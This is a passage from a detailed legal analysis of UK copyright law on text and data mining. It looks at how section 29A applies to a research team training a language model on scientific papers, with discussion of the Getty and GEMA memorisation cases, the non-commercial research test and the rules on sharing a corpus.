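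The evidence on whether the model stored its training images was largely undisputed. Professor Brox, an expert witness, compared a training dataset of about 220 terabytes with the weights for early versions of the model, which took up 3.44 gigabytes. The weights were about 64,000 times smaller, so they could not have stored all the images, though they could have stored a few. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can, through memorisation, produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data. They thought this happened mainly because an image appeared many times in the dataset or the developer ran through the data too often. Nobody showed that the model had memorised any of Getty's pictures.

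The decision therefore helps a developer whose model has not memorised the works at issue, and leaves open what would happen if it had. Nor did it settle whether training is computational analysis under section 29A, because the court never ruled on the training claim. At a later hearing, recorded in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge had the order state that Getty had fought and then abandoned its claims about copying and database right, so that nobody could suggest later that she had decided them. (Stability, as a business, would in any case have struggled to meet the non-commercial condition.)

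At the same hearing, on 16 December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", on which she said "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal is narrower than the original dispute. Her reading stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it, and the court could rule either way on imported model weights without addressing section 29A.

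### Memorised lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The case was brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics largely word for word. The court concluded that the models behind ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained reproductions of them, even though they were stored only as numerical values spread across the model.

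The court accepted that Germany's mining exception could cover the copies a developer makes to assemble a training set, but held that it did not cover lyrics that stayed in the finished model, because keeping them there was not part of the analysis. This first-instance decision was open to appeal and does not bind UK courts. A Hamburg court had already applied an exception to the building of an image dataset in Kneschke v LAION.

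The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights did not contain its pictures, while GEMA had outputs that matched its members' lyrics. A claimant in England with evidence as good as GEMA's could argue under section 17 of the Act that a model's weights are another medium for storing the text electronically. The developer would reply that the weights let a model regenerate a text but don't store it. This reply is weaker when a short prompt reliably reproduces a whole song. Emanuilov and Margoni, who have studied memorisation under EU law, describe "heated debates" among lawyers and deep learning researchers about whether developing and using such models is legal.

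### Publishing the team's model

If the team's model has memorised none of the papers, then on the High Court's reasoning its weights are not an infringing copy and the team may publish them. This would be so even if a court later decided that section 29A did not cover the training, although the team would then be liable for the copies it made during training.

The position would change if the Court of Appeal preferred Getty's reading, under which an article can be an infringing copy because of how it was made. Whether the team could safely publish the weights would then depend on the lawfulness of its training, and so on the meaning of computational analysis. Making the weights would not have infringed copyright if section 29A covered the training, but otherwise the weights could be an infringing copy. An owner who sued over their distribution would still have to show that the team knew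 or had reason to believe that they were an infringing copy. If the team was not distributing them in the course of a business, the owner would also have to show that the distribution was large enough to harm the owner's interests.

Memorised papers are a problem on either reading. If a court followed the Munich court and found that the weights contained substantial parts of a paper, publishing the weights would give copies of those parts to anyone who downloaded the model, and the team would need a licence. Papers under CC BY are already licensed, but the team would have to credit their authors.

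The team also can't assume that its model is too small to have memorised much. A million papers of 6,000 words each, at roughly six bytes a word, come to about 36 gigabytes of text. A language model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. The corpus is less than three times the size of the model, compared with 64,000 times in Professor Brox's example. The team therefore couldn't use his calculation to show that the model was unable to store the papers, though the comparison doesn't show that it did store them.

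Before publishing, the team should remove duplicates from the corpus. A paper may well appear three times, as a preprint, a repository manuscript and the journal's final version, and repetition is the main suspected cause of memorisation. The team should also make no more training passes over the corpus than necessary. After training, it can give the model the opening lines of several thousand papers and check how often the model continues them word for word. The test should include unusual papers, because the experts in Getty thought models were more likely to memorise items unlike the rest of the data.

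If the model still reproduces some papers word for word, the team can remove those papers and train again, or it can keep the weights private and let people use the model through a website. Stability offered such a service, DreamStudio, and Getty accepted that DreamStudio's users never received a copy of the model. A hosted model can still output passages from its training papers, so the team would need a filter to catch them.

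## Research for a non-commercial purpose

Even if training a model counts as computational analysis, section 29A covers the team's copies only if the analysis is "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". A company pays one of the team's doctoral students, and businesses may want to use the finished model. Either fact might take the team outside the exception. In November 2025 Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law at Stockholm University, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that, as far as she knew, section 29A was still untested, and that whether a use is commercial would depend on the facts (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). However, the High Court has considered almost the same words in the older research exception.

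### Two tests in one phrase

The phrase "research for a non-commercial purpose" sets two tests. The analysis must be for research, and that research must have a non-commercial purpose. A drug company that mines journals for promising compounds fails the second test because its research has a commercial purpose. A public library that copies articles to build a search tool for its readers has no commercial purpose, but it fails the first test because it isn't doing research.

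The older exception, in section 29 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, covers fair dealing "for the purposes of research for a non-commercial purpose". Section 29A adds the word "sole". Strictly, "sole" describes the research and not its non-commercial aim, so a researcher with both commercial and non-commercial aims might claim to satisfy the wording. The claim is weak, because the analysis would also serve a second purpose, commercial research. The Intellectual Property Office also takes the stricter view, and told researchers in 2014 that the original purpose must be "solely non-commercial". Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use are less strict. They define non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation", which leaves room for a minor commercial aim.

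Neither test mentions universities or companies. The law firm Bristows points to recital 42 of the 2001 EU directive behind the exception, under which the activity itself determines whether research is non-commercial, and an institution's structure and funding are not decisive. A company can therefore rely on section 29A in theory, though Bristows expects most research in companies to be commercial. Equally, a university laboratory that tests materials for a manufacturer is doing commercial research.

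The exception in section 29A depends on the purpose of the research, though people who work with the law often talk as if it depended on the type of organisation. Richard Mollet of RELX, which owns the journal publisher Elsevier, described the usual outcome when he told the same Lords committee that "a commercial entity" needs the owner's permission to mine (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

It is less clear how remote a commercial benefit must be before it stops counting. Bristows cites a commentary on European copyright law that counts indirect as well as direct economic advantages. Since the 2003 changes, the neighbouring definition of "private study" has excluded study that is "directly or indirectly for a commercial purpose", as the University of Southampton's *UK Copyright Law and Photocopying* explains. Section 29A lacks the words "directly or indirectly", so a researcher can argue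 that remote benefits don't count.

### Green Amps and the intended end use

The leading case on the phrase "research for a non-commercial purpose" involved Green Amps, a wind turbine company. A student who worked there in the 2005 vacations had used a fellow student's login for an academic map service, and the login stayed on the company's computers after he left. Green Amps used it to download digital maps of the whole of Great Britain, in three formats, from Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. A licence for a single computer would have cost more than £16,000 a year.

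When the University of Southampton complained, the company replied that it was doing non-commercial research. The company was developing mapping software to help it prepare planning applications for turbines, and argued that the software still had "Research & Development" status because nobody had yet used it commercially.

In the High Court's *Controller of HM Stationery Office & Anor v Green Amps Ltd* (2007), the deputy judge held that section 29 requires both research and a non-commercial purpose. Even if Green Amps had so far used the maps only for research, that research was for commercial purposes, as was clear from the company's own documents. Its report to Ordnance Survey described the software as part of a commercial tool kit for putting up turbines. In May 2008 the Court of Appeal held, in *Controller of HM Stationery Office and Another v Green Amps Ltd*, that the judge was right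 to decide the case without a trial. It relied on the company's commercial "end goal", according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *OS Map Copyright Infringement*.

A developer therefore can't treat work on a commercial product as non-commercial research just because the product hasn't launched. But the deputy judge also adopted a much wider proposition from *Copinger*, a standard copyright textbook, which presumed that the exception excludes any research that is "contemplated or intended" to be "ultimately used for a purpose which has some commercial value". Taken literally, this would exclude much of applied science. A cancer researcher, for example, nearly always contemplates that a company might one day make a drug from her findings.

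The judge didn't need to go that far, because Green Amps meant to exploit the software itself. The company's managing director argued its case without a lawyer and spent part of the hearing on a "God-given right of access" to the maps, so the court probably heard little about the limits of the phrase. The facts fit a narrower reading just as well, in which the court would ask what the researchers, and anyone directing their work, plan to do with the results.

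The other decision concerned West Yorkshire Police, who had used a company's list of memory addresses to extract data from mobile phones. In the High Court case *Forensic Telecommunications Services Ltd v The Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2011), Mr Justice Arnold found no copyright in the list, so his remarks about the research exception did not decide the case. Like the deputy judge in *Green Amps*, he treated research and non-commercial purpose as separate questions. He concluded that a fair dealing defence would have failed even if copyright had protected the list, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Forensic Telecommunications Services Ltd v. Chief Constable of West*.

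### What researchers have been told

The Intellectual Property Office's 2014 leaflet contrasts two university researchers. One does contract research for an outside company, and the Office thinks she is unlikely to qualify for the exception. The other works in a department that a company partly funds, but she chooses her own topics and can publish without interference. The Office says her mining is "likely to be fine" if her research has a non-commercial purpose. It treats control over the research as better evidence of purpose than the source of funding.

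Solent University's *Copyright for Solent Staff* reproduces further examples from the British Library and the Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells copying licences on behalf of publishers and authors. They class university research and development as non-commercial if it has no link to a commercial venture, along with genuinely pro bono research, but as commercial if the results will go to a company for commercial use. They also class research for a book or conference as commercial if the author expects royalties or a fee. Solent notes that Lionel Bently and his co-authors disagree in their textbook *Intellectual Property Law*, calling the benefit from hoped-for royalties "too remote". The textbook's view is more convincing, since otherwise a historian would lose the exception by signing a contract with a university press.

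The University of Sheffield is more cautious than the Office. It tells staff that work funded by the research councils will normally qualify, but that projects with commercial funders, spin-out companies and patent research usually will not. Under its guidance, staff can't rely on the exception if a commercial partner "might directly or indirectly profit" from the research. Almost any company that funds research might profit from it, so this rule would probably exclude the Office's second researcher in many cases. The rule is a sensible way for a university to avoid being sued, but it is stricter than the Act's wording requires.

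### Applying the test to difficult projects

If a publicly funded team mines journals for links between genes and disease and publishes its findings, the exception covers the team's copies even if a drug company later uses the article to develop a treatment. The Intellectual Property Office told researchers that they may publish their results under licences that permit commercial research, and that "other commercialisation of the research outputs is not restricted either".

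The team's research would probably not become commercial just because its grant application promised economic benefits, as many do. A publisher might object that commercial use was then "contemplated" in *Copinger*'s sense, but a general hope that industry will benefit is at least as remote as a historian's hope for royalties. If such a hope made research commercial, section 29A would exclude much of the medical text mining that the government created it to allow.

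Timing matters most for a university spin-out. If two academics download papers to train a model that their planned company will sell, they are in much the same position as Green Amps, even if they use the university's server. If they train the model to answer a scientific question and think of the company a year later, the copies they made before then were lawful. Once the company exists, any mining it does to improve its product is commercial.

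A team may also release its model under a licence that allows commercial use. This resembles publishing an article under CC BY, which the Office expressly allows. However, the Office was writing in 2014 about research results, and a company can start using a downloaded model within hours, whereas turning an article's findings into a product may take years. A publisher could argue that the team knew businesses would use the model. The team can reply that it wants other researchers to check and reuse its work, and that it gains nothing from business use. That reply should succeed if it is true, but it would fail if the university gave the model away to academics while planning from the start to sell licences to companies.

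Pure research at a commercial laboratory is the hardest kind of project to classify. Suppose a technology company's scientists mine old journals to study how scientific English has changed, publish everything and build nothing from it. Working for a company does not in itself exclude them from the exception. But publishing good research helps the company recruit staff and impress customers, and the scientists may learn techniques that later improve its products. A court that counted these indirect benefits would probably find a commercial purpose. The exception is more likely to apply if the study is unrelated to the company's business, and unlikely to apply if the company is training a language model of the kind it sells. The British Library and the Copyright Licensing Agency treat research relevant to a company's research and development as commercial.

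### When the purpose changes

Some researchers build a corpus for a study and later want to use it for a product. Under section 29A(2)(b), using the copy for anything other than analysis for non-commercial research infringes copyright, unless the owner has authorised the use. The original copying remains lawful. A team that trained a research model on stored papers can't use the same copies to train a commercial model without permission. Deleting the corpus and downloading it again wouldn't help, because the new copies would be made for a commercial purpose.

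The subsection refers to "the copy" and does not mention results. A table of melting points is not a copy of the papers that reported them, so selling the table is not a use of the copy. The same reasoning applies to a trained model, unless it has memorised parts of the papers and so may contain copies. A publisher could argue that anyone who sells a model is still using the papers that shaped it, but this argument seems weak because the model can run after the team has erased every copy of them.

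Publishers can fairly say that the drafters of section 29A were not thinking of models that can write. Such models may be worth much more than a table of facts. In its response to the government's consultation on copyright and AI, RELX asked for official guidance to "make it clearer" that a developer must license the works before commercialising a model trained under the exception. The UK Government recorded the request in its March 2026 report but did not adopt it, and concluded that the existing exceptions were not a significant obstacle to licensing.

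RELX's concern is understandable. Without such a rule, a university could train a model on Elsevier's journals without paying for a mining licence, and a company could then sell the model in competition with RELX's own analytical tools. A business might even encourage a university to train a model on its behalf. Mollet told the Lords committee that companies like his can invest in high-quality data only if they can trade on their intellectual property.

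Section 29A already excludes that last arrangement, since the commercial plan exists when the university makes the copies. If the plan is formed only after the copying, it is difficult to find support in the Act for RELX's position. A copyright licence permits acts that the owner controls, such as copying. If the earlier copying was lawful, the model contains no copies and the company never accesses the corpus, there is no obvious act left to license. RELX's position would therefore require a change in the law, not only new guidance.

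However, a company that takes over a research model will often want to retrain it, update it or connect it to the original papers. Each of these needs a licence if it involves using the stored copies or making new ones. Developers will therefore often have to do what RELX asks, because of the further copying rather than the sale of the earlier model.

A defendant also has to convince the court that the original purpose really was non-commercial. Bristows calls later commercialisation a "grey area" and says that how to prove a past purpose is "anyone's guess", though it expects a judge would want fairly compelling evidence. Records from before the download are likely to be more persuasive than anything written after a dispute begins. Because the purpose of each copy matters under section 29A, a team should review its position whenever its plans change. If it starts negotiating with an investor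 halfway through a project, the next training run may need a licence even though the previous one did not.

### Partnerships and mixed funding

Research organisations say that the distinction between commercial and non-commercial research makes little sense in modern science. The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE), which campaigns for wider mining rights, told the consultation that non-commercial researchers often work in public-private partnerships, have mixed funding or pursue partly commercial goals. It added that public funders often require them to put their findings to practical use. A researcher who promises commercial impact to satisfy a funder can therefore weaken her claim to the exception.

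EARE also reported that researchers often can't answer the questions a publisher asks before granting a licence, because they don't know a project's direction at the start. This makes licensing, the usual alternative to the exception, less useful. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance likewise asked the government for a broader research purpose that would cover partnerships and sharing knowledge with industry. CREATe, the Glasgow copyright centre, wants to avoid the "fork" between commercial and non-commercial research altogether.

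The complaint is strongest for partnerships whose members have different purposes. A university may want to understand a disease while its partner wants a drug, and both may need the same analysis of the same papers. The exception covers only analysis done for the sole purpose of non-commercial research, so a partly commercial analysis does not qualify. The partners could divide the work so that the university mines the papers for its own study and publishes the results for everyone, including the company. But if they agreed in advance that the company would exploit the results, a court might still treat the analysis as partly commercial.

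EARE's main example is Exscientia, a drug discovery company that began at the University of Dundee and later partnered with large pharmaceutical firms. The example shows how academic research becomes a business, but EARE did not claim that section 29A had stopped or delayed any of Exscientia's work. Rosati told the Lords committee that she was "not sure that we have clear evidence that the system has not worked". Projects that researchers abandon on legal advice are rarely recorded, so the lack of examples doesn't disprove the complaint, but it does mean that nobody can say how much research the condition prevents.

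### The company-funded student

The company's funding does not by itself make the hypothetical team's purpose commercial; that depends on the studentship agreement. Suppose the company pays the student's fees and living costs but receives no special rights in the model and no early access to it, while the student and her supervisor choose the topic and she may publish freely. She is then in nearly the same position as the researcher whom the Office thought "likely to be fine", and the team can rely on section 29A for her work. The directive and the Office's leaflet both support this conclusion, though Sheffield's guidance might lead a cautious university lawyer to disagree.

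The answer changes if the company sets the topic, can block publication or has an option to exploit the model, because her research would then look like contract work. In that case, the team should obtain licences for the papers she analyses or renegotiate the agreement before she starts. It shouldn't let her use the shared corpus in the meantime, because using those copies for the company's research would infringe under subsection (2)(b). If the team had built the corpus partly for her, the commercial purpose could also take the original copies outside the exception.

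The exception still applies if businesses later use the published model, as long as the team did not train it for them. Before downloading anything, the team should write down its research questions and its plans for the model, and file them with the studentship agreement. Green Amps lost largely because of what it had written about its own plans.

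## Keeping, crediting and sharing a corpus

Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* still applies after the hypothetical team has downloaded its million papers. The team must credit the papers unless that is impracticable, and it can't give the files to anyone else without the copyright owners' permission. The Act does not say when, if ever, the team must delete the files. The ban on sharing causes the most trouble, because researchers who read about a new model often want the data behind it.

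### Crediting the papers

Section 29A requires an acknowledgement, normally the paper's title and author, to accompany the copy, so it belongs with the copy on the team's server as well as in any article the team publishes. A downloaded PDF normally shows both on its first page, but the plain-text version made for training may not.

The condition does not apply where acknowledgement is impossible "for reasons of practicality or otherwise". In a 2013 submission to the Intellectual Property Office, the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM) wanted those words deleted because it could not foresee a lawful analysis in which a computer was unable to record its sources. The Office kept the words because some analyses would cover too many works to list. Its 2014 leaflet suggests that researchers could instead name the databases they used.

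For scientific papers, STM's argument is fairly strong. *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a corpus of 81.1 million English-language papers, each with a title and at least one author. When the researchers checked a sample of 500 records against the PDFs, the title matched in 93% of cases and the authors in 89%. The records came from hundreds of sources, so a team that downloads directly from publishers should make fewer mistakes.

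The team would therefore struggle to show that crediting a million papers is impossible. It can keep a table with the title, authors and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) for each file, and put the table online when it publishes its results. Naming the databases is a sensible fallback for papers with missing or unreliable records.

### How long the team may keep its copies

UK universities give different advice on keeping copies. LSE tells researchers that the exception covers only the period of analysis, after which they need another exception or a licence. The University of Sheffield considers it "generally low-risk" to keep private, secure copies for checking results.

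The wording of section 29A favours Sheffield. Copyright restricts making copies, and keeping a file on a disk does not make a new copy. Subsection (2) prohibits transferring a copy or using it for another purpose, but rerunning an analysis to verify its results is part of the original purpose. Ministers did limit retention in the short-lived exception for personal copies of music and films, under which people who sold a CD infringed copyright if they kept the copies they had made from it. Section 29A has no similar rule, but it also lacks the express permission to keep copies for verification that EU law gives research organisations.

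LSE's caution makes more sense when the team backs up its files or moves them to a new server. These steps make new copies, which must also be made for computational analysis. A team that keeps a million papers in case somebody finds a use for them has a weak claim to the exception.

A publisher might also argue that "a computational analysis" means one analysis, so the team could not train a second model on the same files. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 singular words in a statute normally include the plural. The Office relied on that rule to explain why researchers may make several copies of a document, and the rule should apply equally to several analyses.

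A subscription contract may set an earlier deadline for deleting copies. The University of Stirling's *Text & Data Mining* guide quotes a clause from Jisc's model licence, which covers some of the library's databases. The clause allows computational analysis but requires users to delete their copies "promptly after the computational analysis has been completed". Sheffield treats such terms as binding. That is probably right, since subsection (5) overrides only terms that prevent or restrict the making of a copy. The team can reasonably say that its analysis isn't complete until it has checked the results, but it probably can't use that argument to keep the copies indefinitely.

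### May one person copy for another?

Subsection (1) lets a person with lawful access make a copy so that "a person who has lawful access" may analyse it. Because the wording is "a person" rather than "that person", one person can apparently copy for another. But under subsection (2)(a), transferring the copy to "any other person" infringes copyright unless the owner has authorised the transfer, even if the recipient also has lawful access.

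The two rules are consistent if "transfer" means giving someone else a copy to hold. One person can then make the copy and another can analyse it, provided the file stays where it is.

A bolder argument is that emailing a file doesn't transfer anything, but it would be rash to rely on this to share a large corpus. The argument is that the sender keeps the original and the recipient gets a new copy, which subsection (1) might permit if both have lawful access. The ban would still apply to recipients without access. This reading adds a qualification to "any other person" that Parliament left out, and the Office's leaflet tells researchers that they can't share their copies.

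The drafting history doesn't settle what counts as a transfer. The 2013 draft covered copies "permanently transferred" to another person. STM feared that "permanently" would leave the rule with no effect, and suggested that "delivered" might be better than "transferred". The Office deleted "permanently", but explained that several respondents had found it redundant. Lending someone a hard drive for a week is probably a transfer if the deletion changed the meaning, but may not be if "transferred" already implied permanence. It is safer for the team to assume that a loan counts.

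A librarian can download papers to a folder on the university's server and let a chemist run his software there. Giving him the files on a drive is riskier. If both are employees, the university could argue that it is a single legal person and holds the copies throughout, but that argument wouldn't help a student who isn't an employee. The librarian can avoid the question by writing a download script for the researcher to run.

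A research group can work from one copy on a shared server if every user has lawful access. It should close the account of anyone who loses that access. A researcher who moves to another university should download the papers again through her new library instead of taking the corpus with her.

**Ordinary cloud storage** is probably acceptable, particularly if the contract bars the provider from using the files. The provider is a separate company, so storing the corpus with it might look like a transfer. The exception for personal copies expressly allowed online storage that only the individual and the provider could reach, and a publisher could argue that section 29A deliberately omits this permission. But the government described the storage wording as a clarification, and a provider that merely stores encrypted files for the team gains no practical use of them. An online AI tool may be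 different. LSE accepts that putting subscribed papers into one could be computational analysis, but warns that infringement is likely if the tool retains them.

**A partner at another university** is "any other person" even if it has an identical subscription, so it should download its own set. Sheffield's licence from the Copyright Licensing Agency may let staff share a couple of articles from a journal issue with a partner at another UK institution that holds the same licence, but it does not cover sharing a corpus. Alternatively, the partner's researchers could log in to the team's server, run their code there and take away only the results. This fits subsection (1) well, provided that they have lawful access to every paper they analyse and cannot download the text.

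The rule seems wasteful because it makes two universities download the same 600,000 papers. Its best defence is that a publisher can control who downloads from its own site but can't check whether everyone who receives a copy from a colleague has a subscription.

The rules on sale and hire in subsections (3) and (4) go further than the ban on transfer because they also cover offers. If the university advertised its copies of subscription papers for £500, they would count as infringing copies for the purposes of that offer, even if nobody bought them. If a sale infringes copyright, the copy remains an infringing one for later purposes, so the buyer can't rely on the university having made it lawfully. The team shouldn't charge other laboratories for a drive containing the corpus, even to cover its costs.

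### What the team can publish instead of full text

UC Berkeley's guidance on international mining projects distinguishes between sharing a database, reporting facts and quoting. The distinction is useful in the UK too, because the ban on transfer covers copies of the papers, not everything the team learns from them.

The safest substitute for the corpus is a list of DOIs with code that downloads the papers. Users then need their own lawful access. The list shouldn't include abstracts unless their licences allow it, since an abstract can be a copyright work in its own right. Even metadata alone carries some risk if the team extracts much of it from one supplier's database. Westenberger and Farmaki (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Cultural Heritage Research* that the database right may protect dates and identifiers that copyright does not. Burrow (2021) points out in *The Law of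 Data Scraping* that the 2014 exception dealt with only one of several legal protections for data.

The team can also publish word counts, which Sheffield lists among the findings that researchers can normally share. A table showing that "enzyme" appears 14 times in a paper reveals almost nothing about how the author wrote it. Counts of longer phrases are riskier. If the team published every five-word sequence in a paper, each would overlap the next by four words, and software could join them to recover much of the text. To reduce this risk, the team could publish only sequences that appear in many different papers.

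A table of extracted facts, such as melting points, carries little copyright risk if it omits the sentences the facts came from. The database right may still apply if most of the facts come from one collection.

Annotations can be stored apart from the text. An entry might record that characters 1,204 to 1,215 of a paper name a chemical, without reproducing the name. The copyright risk is low, but the entry is useful only to someone whose text file exactly matches the one annotated. A different version of the conversion software might add a space near the beginning and shift every later position by one.

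Short extracts need the separate quotation exception. LSE explains that the original must already be available to the public, the extract must be no longer than its purpose requires, and the use must be fair. The team should also credit the source wherever possible. The exception probably covers a few dozen sentences that illustrate the model's errors. Publishing a paragraph from each of a million papers as training data is much harder to justify, because the paragraphs would serve as a substitute corpus rather than illustrate a specific point.

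Embeddings are the least certain case. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and similar texts have similar lists. One embedding for a whole paper is unlikely to preserve its wording, but a separate embedding for every sentence may preserve enough for software to reconstruct some of the sentences. The Munich court found that a model's numerical weights contained song lyrics, which shows that a text can remain protected when it is stored as numbers.

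How an embedding is made also affects how safe it is to publish. Lo and colleagues made embeddings from the passages in which other papers cited a given paper, replacing each citation with an identifier. The software learnt about a paper from the text around its identifier and never needed the paper's own text. The resulting groups corresponded closely to subject categories in machine learning. These embeddings would be safer to publish than ones that encode each sentence, but they are less useful for studying what a paper says.

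### The cost to reproducibility

When the government published the draft exception, a reply in the mailing-list thread *Draft regulations allowing non-commercial 'data analysis' published for comment* (2013) called for annotated corpora to be available for reference, at least in whole sections such as "materials and methods". Section 29A does not give researchers the right to share corpora in this way.

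If the team publishes only DOIs and code, another group can try to rebuild the corpus, but that group may lack some subscriptions, and websites may have replaced or removed some papers. The team can also publish a checksum for each cleaned text file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The other group can then test whether its file is identical without seeing the original. LSE also advises researchers to document their sources and methods when they can't keep the data. These measures don't let a referee inspect a paper that she has no right to access.

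Keeping a corpus private makes it harder for other researchers to work out why models trained on different corpora perform differently. SciBERT, a 2019 language model for scientific text, was trained on a corpus that was not public. Lo and colleagues trained a similar model on S2ORC. Their training corpus was nearly five times larger than SciBERT's, covered more disciplines and had been cleaned differently. Their model did better on many tasks, such as finding relations between chemicals and proteins (84.59 against 83.64), but worse on both tests of classifying why authors cite a paper. Without access to SciBERT's corpus, outsiders couldn't change one of these factors at a time to find out which mattered.

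### Corpora built to be shared

Teams can avoid most of these problems by using openly licensed papers. An open licence supplies the owner's permission that subsection (2) requires.

*Elsevier OA CC-BY Corpus* (Kershaw and Koeling, 2020) describes a collection of 40,091 articles that Elsevier had published under CC BY since 2014. Kershaw and Koeling tried to draw 2,000 articles from each of 27 broad subject groups, but some groups had too few. The corpus contains 7,273 articles classed as medicine and 40 as dentistry, with some articles counted in several groups. Each file contains an article's text, split into sentences, with its metadata and references.

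The articles came from their own publisher, which makes their licences unusually reliable. Anyone may share them, even commercially, if they credit the source, link to the licence and indicate any changes. Some articles in the corpus are incomplete because Kershaw and Koeling removed sentences with too much markup. This particularly affected mathematics.

S2ORC is much larger, but its legal basis is less clear. Lo and colleagues released the full text of 8.1 million papers they identified as open access, and only the bibliographies of the other papers they had as PDFs. They counted a paper as open access if it came from one of three archives or was listed as open access in Unpaywall, a database of free papers. Papers that meet these criteria are free to read, but their licences may not allow redistribution, so a UK team may not have permission to republish all 8.1 million.

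Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test in *The Common Pile v0.1*, excluding licences that forbid commercial use or modified versions. They collected about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including papers, code, patents and public-domain books. For research papers, they kept only the openly licensed ones in a collection based on S2ORC, and added openly licensed articles from PubMed Central and the preprint server arXiv.

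Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether the copyright owner had supplied the licence. People sometimes repost a protected work under a licence they have no right to grant, which the paper calls "license laundering". They left out OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research, because they could not trust its licensing information. They did not accept an open licence on a whole dataset as proof that each document in it was open. They admit that some mistakes probably remain.

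To test the collection, they trained two models with seven billion weights each. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. This shows that a research team can train a useful model and publish the data too. It doesn't show that open text is enough for a leading model, because those Llama models date from 2023 and are far behind the best current systems. Openly licensed papers also may not represent the whole literature, which is a drawback for a team studying scientific papers.

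### What the team may give its partner and the public

The team may send the German partner the 300,000 openly licensed papers if it follows each paper's licence. It should check each licence on the publisher's page and record it beside the paper. The team should take particular care with licences that forbid modified versions, because its cleaned text might count as one.

For the 600,000 subscription papers, the team should send DOIs, download code, checksums and annotations. The partner can then obtain the papers through its own subscriptions, subject to German law. The team should do the same for the 100,000 free papers without a licence, because permission to read them does not include permission to redistribute them. If the partner can't rebuild part of the corpus, its researchers could use the team's server to analyse the papers they have lawful access to, but they shouldn't copy the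 text off it.

The team can share the openly licensed papers with the public on the same terms, along with the DOIs, code, checksums, word counts and annotations for the whole million. Whether it can publish the model's weights depends mainly on whether the model has memorised any papers. The team should also consider training a second model on only the 300,000 open papers. Other researchers could then reproduce that model from start to finish, and comparing the two models would indicate roughly what the closed papers added.

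## Contracts, database right and download limits

Section 29A protects the hypothetical team from a claim for copyright infringement, but publishers can still stop the team copying their papers by relying on the university's journal contracts or the database right, or by blocking bulk downloads. Section 29A overrides most contractual bans on mining, but it does not limit the database right, and the official remedy for technical barriers rarely applies to online journals.

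### Contract terms that the exception overrides

Subsection (5) overrides only terms that prevent or restrict copying under section 29A, so a publisher can't enforce a ban on text mining against a chemist doing non-commercial research. It can still enforce the ban against a company that subscribes on the same terms. The blog post *Content-mining; Why do Universities agree to restrictive publisher contracts?* criticised UK universities for signing such bans although no law obliged them to. These bans have little legal effect on non-commercial research, but university researchers who read the licence may give up. Secker, Morrison and colleagues (2016), in *To boldly go… the librarian's role in text and data mining*, therefore wanted librarians to understand the law well and be assertive.

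The subsection does not require publishers to sell access, nor does it limit what they charge for it. If a university already pays for a journal, a demand for a further fee before anyone may mine it restricts copying that the section allows and is probably unenforceable. A fee for an extra service, such as sending the papers on a hard drive, is probably enforceable. Cranfield University's *Publisher policies* quotes a licence from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics that forbids mining except where it is "demanded under law in the country of the Licensee". The institute may charge extra for any other mining it agrees to. A UK university can fairly read the quoted words as covering section 29A, although the section permits mining and doesn't demand it.

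Limits on download speed are harder to classify. Read literally, a term that allows only 100 papers a day restricts the making of copies, and subsection (5) has no exemption for reasonable limits. But the Intellectual Property Office says in guidance that publishers may take "reasonable measures" to keep their networks secure and stable, as long as these don't prevent or unreasonably restrict mining. The guidance doesn't bind the courts, but a judge would probably be reluctant to hold that researchers may download as fast as they like. If one publisher held 100,000 of the team's papers, a limit of one paper every five seconds would let the team finish in about six days, and it would have little reason to complain. With a limit of 100 papers a day, the work would take 1,000 days, and the team could argue that the limit amounted to a ban.

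A publisher may also suspend the university's access when it notices heavy downloading. If the publisher's only ground is an unenforceable ban on mining, the university can argue that the publisher has broken the contract. If the researcher ignored a reasonable limit on download speed, the suspension probably stands. In either case, the whole campus may lose access to the publisher's journals during the dispute, and subsection (5) provides no quick way to restore it. It is unclear how often this happens. Jisc had heard of one institution that lost access for a week. However, in *University of Cambridge's model reply on restrictions on content mining* (PMR, 2014), Cambridge's library stated that it had never lost a resource for breaching terms on text mining.

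The greatest uncertainty is whether subsection (5) applies to contracts governed by foreign law. English courts normally apply the law that the parties chose, and the subsection does not mention foreign-law contracts. A UK university could argue that Parliament meant to protect all non-commercial mining in the UK, since otherwise a publisher could escape the rule by choosing New York law. The publisher could reply that the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 has an express rule against this, while section 29A has none.

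The outcome could depend on which country's law governs the contract. Authors Alliance's *Restricting Innovation* (2024) explains that publishers in the United States can use contracts to take away researchers' rights under fair use, the country's flexible exception to copyright. Even if US law governed the contract, copying in the UK under section 29A would not infringe UK copyright, so the publisher could sue only for breach of contract.

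### Clauses that forbid the use of AI

Publishers have recently begun to add clauses about AI to their licences. Jisc, which negotiates for UK universities, described the trend in *Guidance on resisting restrictive AI clauses in licences* (2024). By July 2026, most suppliers to the library of City St George's, University of London, did not allow people to put their content into generative AI products, according to Paterson's *Text or data mining and use of AI*.

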